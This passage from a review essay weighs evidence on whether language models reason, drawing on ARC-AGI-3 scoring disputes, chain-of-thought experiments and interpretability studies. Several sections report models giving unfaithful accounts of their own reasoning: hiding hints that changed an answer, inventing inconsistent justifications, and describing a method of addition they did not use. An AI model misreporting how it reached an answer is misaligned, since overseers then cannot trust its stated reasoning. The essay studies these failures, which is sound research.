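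ARC-AGI-3's designers had planned to publish official scores without a harness, because a harness can contain its builder's ideas about how to win. In their own trials, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program's predictions. That resembles good scientific reasoning, but the 99% score comes from public games, which anyone can study in advance. When a game went badly, they also reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

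OpenAI made a different complaint about ARC Prize's setup, which discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI turned on two general settings, also used in ChatGPT, that keep the reasoning and summarize older material. With both on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

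Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a reply, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings open to all customers, provided that testers state the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes two scores on the private games. One uses its standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and the other uses the provider's own memory features.

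| Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%, while Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software used to run it. Memory made a large difference. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features even at the lowest reasoning setting, and no more than 62.7% without them at any setting. But these features contain no information about the games, so Astra had to work out for itself anything it remembered about them. People also keep their memory between moves, so the score with memory is better for comparing Astra with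 people. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and that users were still finding faults in the model.

### Planned steps or moved goalposts

In 2019 Chollet wrote that a program with human-level scores on ARC could learn, from a handful of examples, a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to handle problems one hasn't learned a method for. He also listed the test's weaknesses and called it a work in progress.

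When o3 passed ARC in 2024, François Chollet wrote that the test was "not an acid test for AGI", and that he and his colleagues had said so dozens of times that year. ARC-AGI-2 had been in preparation since 2022, and work on a third version had started. He predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2. By his criterion, artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

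ARC-AGI-3's designers defined a pass before any model came close. A system had to match or exceed human efficiency, on average, in private games it was seeing for the first time. Astra, with its memory features, used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged that "Astra clears this bar" and that it had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It did not regard Astra as AGI, however, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often doesn't.

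On this record, the new versions were planned steps. The designers did not claim that passing would prove AGI, published each new test before models attempted it, and thought more highly of AI after each success. They also had some evidence that training data gave models a shortcut. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's color codes, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or any colors. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, though they could not say how much it had helped.

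Chollet's criterion for AGI is harder to defend as a test because no score can meet it. It is met only when designers can no longer think of tasks that ordinary people can do and models can't. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal says it will be about creating genuinely new ideas. If ordinary people can't do the new tasks either, a model's failure won't count against it under Chollet's criterion.

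*ARC-AGI-3* states that "Modern-day models excel at reasoning, precisely corroborated by ARC-AGI-2 progress," in a passage about what the first two tests had detected. It immediately adds that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge of the field and something can check their answers exactly, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. This contrast is too sharp, since people also reason better about familiar things. The designers also believe that the largest models had trained on many ARC-like puzzles, by accident or design, which makes the scores weaker evidence of reasoning. Proponents can quote the paper as granting that models reason, but only within limits that many skeptics would recognize.

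In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and said its success vindicated his long-held view that AI needs symbolic models of the world. Astra had kept notes on the games in its own compact, algebra-like shorthand. Marcus said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks. Testing that prediction would require specifying the tasks and a pass mark.

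### Right answers from wrong rules

A correct grid doesn't show which rule a model followed. Suppose a designer wants solvers to keep the largest shape, but in every demonstration the largest shape is also the only blue one. A solver that keeps the blue shape will be right until the colors change.

Beger and colleagues, whose team included Melanie Mitchell, looked for rules of this kind by asking models to explain their answers to grid puzzles. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler set built around ideas such as inside and outside, and the researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, a different rule that also worked, or wrong. When the puzzles were presented as text, some models were as accurate as people, but their rules relied more often on surface features and captured the intended idea far less often than people's rules did. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a system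 that has solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related ones.

A rule that fits every demonstration is a reasonable inference, even if the task's designer intended a different one. The rule a model states may also differ from the one it used.

ARC-AGI-3 can reveal that a model has inferred a wrong rule without requiring the model to state it, because the next level may depend on the right one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions but wrongly inferred that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

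### Small models with known training data

Researchers can be certain what is new to a model if they train it themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University trained small language models from scratch to transform strings of letters. One operation moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD became NOPQ. Another shifted the positions of the letters, so ABCD might become BCDA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string.

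The models were almost perfect on the combinations they had practiced but nearly always failed on new ones, even when they had practiced each operation as part of other combinations. They also failed when the strings were a little longer or shorter than those in the training data. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage that disappears outside the range of that data.

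The experiment shows that fluent intermediate steps can come from a system that has not learned the general rule. It is weaker evidence about large models, which train on far more varied material and often go through reinforcement learning. Training on only two or three combinations does little to make a network learn that operations combine freely. The network that Millière and Buckner describe was also small, but it learned a general procedure for tracing variables through programs. Zhao and colleagues' models also recovered quickly after training on a small amount of the new material. The researchers regarded this as a patch, but by Chollet's standard, learning from few examples counts in a system's favor.

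Other small networks have done better on unfamiliar tasks. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, has only 76,000 adjustable values and isn't trained before the test. It starts each puzzle with random values, learns from that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and solves 20% of one ARC-AGI-1 set. It can't have memorized similar puzzles, but its designers built in helpful assumptions, such as that certain changes to a grid leave the puzzle essentially the same. Many people would hesitate to call this reasoning, since the network just adjusts its values until it has a compact description of the puzzle. If they are right, solving some new puzzles isn't enough to count as reasoning, and the proportion solved matters.

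### How to show that a task is new

Developers of the largest models keep their training data secret, so an outsider can't check what a model has seen. Keeping the test private helps keep exact copies out of the training data, though not completely, since testers have to send 55 of the private games to the companies' servers to test their models.

Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of ARC, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that this can produce millions of examples, until little in the private puzzles is new to the model. For this reason, the designers made the private games differ from the public ones. As a rule of thumb, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. This rule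 compares games with one another, and applying it to a model's training data would require access to that data.

Even an unsolved mathematical problem isn't entirely new, since a method similar to the one it requires may have worked on another problem. People would also fail at a task that had nothing in common with anything they had met before, and even ARC relies on what small children know. Novelty is therefore a matter of degree. Before seeing the score, skeptics and proponents would have to agree on how much a task must differ from the training data, and the developer would have to let someone search that data for anything more similar.

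## Experiments on the written chain of thought

When a reasoning model solves an unfamiliar task, it also writes pages of text that appear to show how it reached its answer. Bubeck treats this text as reasoning that anyone can read, while Kambhampati doubts that it describes how the model got its answer. Researchers have tested whether writing the text improves answers, whether its steps cause the answer, and whether its meaning matches what happened inside the model. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a long text might improve an answer by giving the network more chances to compute, even if the words had nothing to do with the computation.

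### Whether writing improves answers

Skeptics and proponents agree that writing out a chain of thought can improve a model's answers, but they disagree on why. The words may store partial results that the model needs later, or the extra tokens may help regardless of their meaning. Researchers can test this by replacing the words with dots, which keeps the extra tokens but removes their meaning.

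Pfau, Merrill and Bowman at New York University trained small models to say whether a list contains three entries whose sum ends in 0 in every position (*Let's Think Dot by Dot*, 2024). For the list (0,5), (7,5), (2,2), (1,3), the answer is yes, because the last three entries add up to (10,10). On lists of 12 longer entries, models that had to answer at once scored 66%, close to guessing, while models that first produced a row of dots scored 100%. The dots carried no information, but a model could do part of the work at each one, such as adding a different pair of entries.

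The models needed special training to benefit from the dots. Half of their training examples had the sums of pairs written out where the dots would go. A model trained only on dots did no better than one that answered immediately, and the same was true of nearly all the models whose worked examples had steps that depended on earlier results. Theory suggests a limit because a network has a fixed number of layers. Dots let it do more operations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of them. For a longer sequence, it has to write down a result and read it back.

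Recent large models benefit from meaningless filler tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 answered fairly easy competition problems without written reasoning, and its score rose from 45% to 51% when filler text came before the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. They also decoded the intermediate values from the network's activity. With filler, these values emerged much as they do when the model answers immediately, whereas with written reasoning each value emerged just before the model wrote it. So written reasoning works differently from filler, at least on this task.

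Full sentences may be unnecessary, though. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) kept only the numbers and symbols in the chains of thought for tasks such as multiplication, with little effect on the models' performance. *State over Tokens* (2025) suggests treating the tokens as a record that carries a computation from one run of the network to the next. The computation may not use them the way an English reader would.

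### Whether the steps cause the answer

In 2023 researchers began to cut chains of thought short or insert errors into them. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models often reached the same answer anyway.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, asked for the answer straight after it, and recorded how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They then repeated this with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too, in case those steps had been making up for the altered one. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

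score = ½(|p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>| + |p<sub>3</sub> − p<sub>4</sub>|)

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities with the original and the altered step when the earlier steps are intact, and p<sub>3</sub> and p<sub>4</sub> are the corresponding probabilities when the earlier steps are not intact. If altering a step lowers the probability from 90% to 80% with the earlier steps intact and from 40% to 10% without them intact, the step scores 0.2.

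Zhao and colleagues called a step decorative if it scored 0.005 or less. In tests of recent open models on a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The often-quoted figure that 30% to 60% of steps have minimal causal effect comes from these results. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps and asked for the answer again.

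These percentages may overstate how much of the text is idle. A step that picks a good method at the start of a long solution could score close to zero, because the model still can't give the answer right after it. Later steps did score higher on average. Deleting steps from a finished chain has a similar weakness, since the remaining steps may contain results that the model reached using the deleted ones. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues partly answers this objection. After they trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains, its own chains became a third shorter while its accuracy stayed at 88%, so it had apparently not needed everything it used to write.

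How much a model depends on its written reasoning also varies with the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) inserted a false step into a correct chain of thought, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Google's Gemma-2-9B then got the answer wrong in 3.9% of cases on grade-school word problems, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The word problems had received only numerical errors and the other tasks only verbal ones, so the paper also tested numerical errors on harder arithmetic, where the model got 64.5% wrong.

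The low figure for word problems is hard to interpret because a model could recover from a false step either by ignoring its own text or by noticing the mistake. Jia and Mu had another AI model judge which had happened. The judge classified between 4% and 89% of the recoveries as ignoring the error, depending on its instructions. Two people also labeled a sample, and when they disagreed with the judge, they usually thought the tested model had ignored the error.

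A more informative test changes a step so that a specific different answer should follow. Suppose a prompt states that Blen's guardian is Torv, Torv's rival is Quim and Sarp's rival is Dast. A model asked for the rival of Blen's guardian should write "Torv" and then "Quim". If a researcher changes "Torv" to "Sarp" in the model's text, a model that uses its written steps should answer "Dast".

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran tests of this kind on problems with invented words and two to six steps. When they edited the text of a step, the small model Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. When they instead left the text alone and replaced the network's activity at that step with activity from a run in which the step was different, it did so 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activity in a random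 place. An even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, depended less on its steps, and its rate fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones. The problems are simple lookups, but the results show that a model's steps can determine its answer in the way their meaning suggests.

### Training on the wrong traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Kambhampati's group changed the text that models learn from. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), they trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models learned to write a trace before the path, listing every square considered by A\*, a standard search program. A program can check these traces more easily than ordinary English. Other models learned from the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze came with the trace of a different maze. The researchers later trained the models with reinforcement learning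 that rewarded correct paths and ignored the traces.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths | Valid traces among those | Correct paths after reinforcement learning | Valid traces among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | None | 10.0% | – | not tested | – |
| Corridors | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Corridors | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Caves | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
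| Caves | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

The swapped traces helped at least as much as the correct ones, although they described other mazes. Mixing a few swapped traces in with correct ones lowered accuracy, so a consistent format may matter more than correct content. In the cave mazes, reinforcement learning made the paths better and the traces worse. Results were largely similar when the researchers further trained Qwen3 8B, a general language model.

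This is strong evidence that text can improve answers without meaning what it appears to mean. It doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them, because the researchers swapped the traces in the training data and not in a trained model's output. In the corridor mazes, a correct path nearly always followed a valid trace, even though one illegal operation made a whole trace invalid. But in a separate experiment with mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only about half of the correct paths followed a valid trace. The model had evidently not learned the search method in a way that it could extend to longer searches.

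### Whether the words match what happened inside

Checking that each step follows from the last is not enough to show that a chain of thought is faithful to the process that produced the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a model could settle on an answer first and then write a consistent justification.

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought omits something that influenced the answer by introducing an influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C and its chain of thought doesn't mention the suggestion, the chain of thought has omitted something that influenced the answer.

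In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 open reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures depend partly on how acknowledgments are classified. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart. Leaving out the hint also doesn't prove that the written reasoning played no part in the answer, since a model could take the hinted answer as a guess and then use the reasoning to check it.

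Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash said that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again, this time arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

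Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much more accurate on one question than on the other, and if its errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to similar questions. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. The researchers concede that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, which could produce similar contradictions even if the model had not decided on its answer in advance. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found many more cases on natural prompts, including some in which the chain of thought contained no false reason but omitted important parts of the decision.

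Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks very unfaithful in the hint study and almost perfectly faithful in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, but the two rates measure different things. The hint study counted only answers that a hint had swayed. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, and could detect a bias only if it was strong enough to make the model contradict itself. Neither rate measures how often an ordinary chain of thought leaves out something important.

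A third method compares the text with the network's activity as the model writes. For *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program called a probe to predict a model's final answer from that activity. On easy knowledge questions, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the text gave any sign of it. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text converged on the answer at about the same rate.

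The same study looked at passages in which a model seems to change its mind, such as "aha" moments. According to its abstract, these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe also shifts a lot. But in one of its main comparisons, on the easy questions, they were only a little over twice as common per step in responses where the probe was not highly confident throughout as in responses where it was. These passages do seem to carry some information about the model's uncertainty, but a reader can't assume that any particular "aha" reflects a real change of mind.

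### Approximate retrieval or human-like reasoning

Many of these results fit Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval, on which a model assembles its answer from similar material in its training data. He told Quanta Magazine that, given how language models learn, describing one's reasoning step by step before answering should be much harder than guessing the answer. In his view the intermediate tokens make a good guess more likely and don't narrate anything. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, express this as an inequality. For a task T, there may be some extra text A such that

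P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T),

and training teaches the model to produce text of that kind. Nothing in the inequality requires A to make sense to people. The paper calls the idea speculative.

The hypothesis predicts that irrelevant text in a familiar format should sometimes help as much as relevant text, and that correct answers should sometimes follow invalid steps. It also predicts that models should improve fastest where a computer can check their answers, and should fail on problems that need many more steps than their training covered. The maze experiments support the first two predictions in small models. The other two don't distinguish retrieval from reasoning, because a system learning to reason would also improve fastest where it got reliable feedback, and might also make mistakes in long procedures.

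The experiment with invented words is harder to explain with this hypothesis. The training data can't have contained the answers, yet changing a step usually led the model to the answer that followed from the new step. Kambhampati could reply that the model had retrieved a familiar pattern for looking things up and filled in the new words. But a pattern that works with any words is close to a general rule, which some definitions of reasoning require. To distinguish retrieving such a pattern from applying a general rule, he would have to say how far a problem can differ from the training data before retrieval should fail.

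Bubeck's claim that the model reasons as a human would is also hard to test. When Quanta Magazine asked whether OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem had relied on anything besides the model's chain of thought, he replied that the company had released the chain of thought and anyone could look at it. But the published text was a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had produced with another OpenAI model. Such a summary can show that a sensible argument leads from the problem to the proof, but not whether the model's own text contained that argument, because the editors may have removed dead ends or supplied missing connections.

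Bubeck's view predicts that a model will depend on its intermediate steps when solving hard problems, and the results on difficult tasks give this some support. But such dependence isn't unique to human reasoning. The search algorithm A\* also depends on its steps, and few people would say it reasons as they do.

### People's accounts of their own reasoning

People's explanations of their own decisions are unreliable too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position, and when asked, almost all denied that it had mattered. A chain of thought that fails to mention a hint is similar, and it doesn't show that a model can't reason any more than the stocking study shows that people can't.

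The comparison is imperfect because the shoppers explained their choice afterward, while a model writes its chain of thought before its answer. Kambhampati and colleagues, who cite Nisbett and Wilson, therefore distinguish explanations given after an answer from text written before it, and criticize only the latter. A chain of thought is more like scratch work. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper needs the partial products, and if another person secretly changed one, the total would probably be wrong in a predictable way. Scratch work can also include doodles and abandoned attempts, so not everything a reasoner writes down has to be a necessary step.

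Kempt and Lavie add that people often rely on experience and fast intuition, and that it is odd to expect models to be free of flaws that most people share. This is a fair objection to a test that requires perfect faithfulness, but it doesn't help a proponent who offers the chain of thought as evidence, because if such evidence is weak for people, it is also weak for machines.

### What the text would have to show

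A chain of thought is good evidence of reasoning on a problem if it meets three conditions:

1. The model needs the steps. It usually fails if it has to answer without them.
2. The steps are valid. Each one follows from the problem or from earlier steps, according to a program or a qualified judge.
3. Editing a step changes the answer correctly. If a tester replaces a result with a different one, the model reaches the answer that follows from the replacement, and if the tester only rewords the step, the answer stays the same.

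A justification written after the model has settled on an answer can be valid, but the model didn't need it to reach that answer. The swapped maze traces improved accuracy but were never valid. A model that copies whatever it wrote last may respond to edits in its chain of thought, but it will follow bad steps as readily as good ones.

The third condition needs care because a good reasoner may notice a false step and correct it. In the example with invented words, the prompt still states that Blen's guardian is Torv, so a model is right to reject "Sarp". A tester could avoid this by hiding the facts behind a step once the model has written it, or by telling the model to take the new result as given. The tester must also know what answer should follow from the edit, which is easy to work out in arithmetic but difficult in a long proof.

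Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the prompt and the intermediate tokens lead to the solution "in some logical way". A model that met all three conditions on varied, unfamiliar problems would be strong evidence that they do. A failure would rule out using the text as evidence, but the model might still have reasoned in some other way, because the experiments with dots show that a model can compute without meaningful text.

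Outsiders can already run such a test on open models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so these companies would have to run the test themselves or give independent testers access to the text.

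## Evidence from inside the network

A model can work out an answer without writing down the steps. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. To learn how a model reached such an answer, researchers have to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computation inside a network.

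### Probing, patching and tracing

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Anyone who runs the model can record these numbers, but they come without labels, so it is hard to find out what they represent.

Probing tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model identifies the state when it reads about an American city. She runs the model on many sentences about cities, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small program to name the state from those activations alone. If the program is right about cities that weren't in its training data, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers found many kinds of information this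 way, including grammatical categories and sentence length. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what to conclude from the presence of such information.

Patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies some activations from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the answer changes to fit the copied information, those activations help produce the answer.

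Both methods require researchers to know what they are looking for, whereas tracing can reveal steps that nobody expected. As *Circuit Tracing* explains, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a more readable "replacement model" to imitate part of the network. Its units, called features, tend to respond to one recognizable thing each, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers calculate how strongly each feature promoted the others on a given prompt and drop the weak connections, which leaves a diagram of the route from prompt to answer. The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers strengthen or suppress the same features in the original model and observe the effects.

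### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completed the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

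The diagram showed features for Dallas promoting features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to say a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

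The researchers then asked the model about the state containing Oakland and noted which features represented California. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although Dallas was still in the prompt. Other replacements worked too, but features for places that aren't US states sometimes had to be made much stronger before the answer changed.

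Memorizing a sentence about Dallas would not lead a model to answer Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues call this genuine two-step reasoning, but they also found signs of a shortcut working alongside it, so a model can apparently reason and retrieve on the same question. A process skeptic could correctly object that each step is itself a retrieval, first of Texas and then of Austin, but a person would recall the same two facts. It is reasoning in the ordinary sense because the second step depends on the result of the first. Someone who defines reasoning as following general rules would want more evidence.

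### Planning a rhyme

In the same study, Lindsey and colleagues looked at how the model writes a couplet. After a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", the model wrote that his hunger was "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

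These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. In one case, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line about a meadow's "verdant green", which doesn't rhyme.

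Training to predict the next token can produce a model that prepares for a word several tokens away. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the plan. Holding two candidate words in advance is much simpler than a chess player's search through several moves, and the experiment doesn't show that the model compares complete lines of verse before choosing one.

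### Rules that work for any word

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a mechanism that ignores content. They gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, two examples of a three-word pattern and asked it to complete a third. In an ABA pattern the last word repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. The model was right 95% of the time, and associations between the words couldn't help because the words were random. Marcus and colleagues used such patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules.

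Their patching experiment separated the rule from the word. Here is an example with made-up prompts:

```
ABA:  cup sky cup    pen door pen    lamp road ...
ABB:  sky cup cup    door pen pen    road lamp ...
```

The right answer to both is "lamp". Suppose a researcher copies activations from the ABB run into the ABA run. If they carry the word, the answer will still be "lamp". If they carry the instruction to repeat the second word, the answer will become "road", which is wrong for both of the original prompts. Yang and colleagues measured the effect as

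score = (r<sub>after</sub> − l<sub>after</sub>) − (r<sub>before</sub> − l<sub>before</sub>),

where r and l are the network's raw scores for "road" and "lamp". If the model favored "lamp" by 6 points before the copying and favors "road" by 2 points afterward, the score is 2 − (−6) = 8.

They calculated such scores for every attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The high-scoring heads formed three stages. Heads in early layers labeled each word by its role in the pattern, heads in middle layers predicted which role came next, and heads in later layers fetched the word with that role. Switching off the top heads of any one stage quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost no heads were left.

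This is better evidence of a general rule than the Dallas example, because the mechanism works with arbitrary words. Yang and colleagues call it "strikingly at odds" with the view of language models as approximate retrieval engines. But the task is tiny, and a skeptic can fairly say that repeating the right word is nothing like proving a theorem. The abstraction was also imperfect, because the early and middle heads kept some information about the particular words. This might help explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

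### Arithmetic by heuristics, and a map with impossible streets

Other studies have found mechanisms that look less like reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route estimates that the sum is near 92, and another uses the memorized fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

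Nikankin and colleagues had reported something similar in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found that arithmetic in several open models depended largely on a small set of neurons. Each neuron responded to a narrow pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and made answers that fit the pattern more likely. They described this as a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor simple memorization.

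These results are evidence against the claim that models add by following the rule taught in school, but they are weaker evidence that models don't reason. Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 was also active in many texts that never mention addition. One was a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. That year is 1995, the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. People also use a memorized table for single digits, so the model's method is unusual mainly because it includes a rough estimate.

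The two-route account also predicts the model's mistakes. If the rough estimate is off by more than 5, the last digit will still be right but the answer will be off by 10. For 31 + 42, an estimate of 79 would lead to 83 instead of 73. A person who forgets to carry also gets answers that are off by 10, but always too low, and only in sums that require carrying, which this one doesn't. A model's wrong answers could therefore help show which method it was using.

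A model can also predict well without having a coherent picture of its subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current location from the activations. But they often failed a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection, a network with a correct map should allow the same onward journeys after both. The street map implied by the networks' directions contained streets that don't exist, and forcing the networks to take detours caused many failures. These were small networks trained only on routes, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models. But it shows that good predictions and a successful probe don't establish that a network has an accurate model of its domain.

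### Unspoken steps in a newer model

Researchers have also begun to study the mechanisms of reasoning models, but the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that this work has not fully progressed from description to systematic understanding. One of the more ambitious studies, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5.

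Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word, it finds the pattern of activations that tends to make the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts so that it wouldn't depend on any one context. The lens turns the model's activations at a given moment into a short list of words the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them. When the model had to calculate 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7.

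The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss the study in Anthropic's collection of invited responses (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They were struck by an experiment with a Spanish passage, in which the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

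One change altered several answers in the right way, which would be hard to explain if the model had memorized each answer separately. Suppressing all the representations that the lens picks out left the model fluent but impaired its more complex internal reasoning. The lens can miss steps because its basic form finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) presented an improved version that picks up intermediate results more reliably.

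### Four candidate criteria

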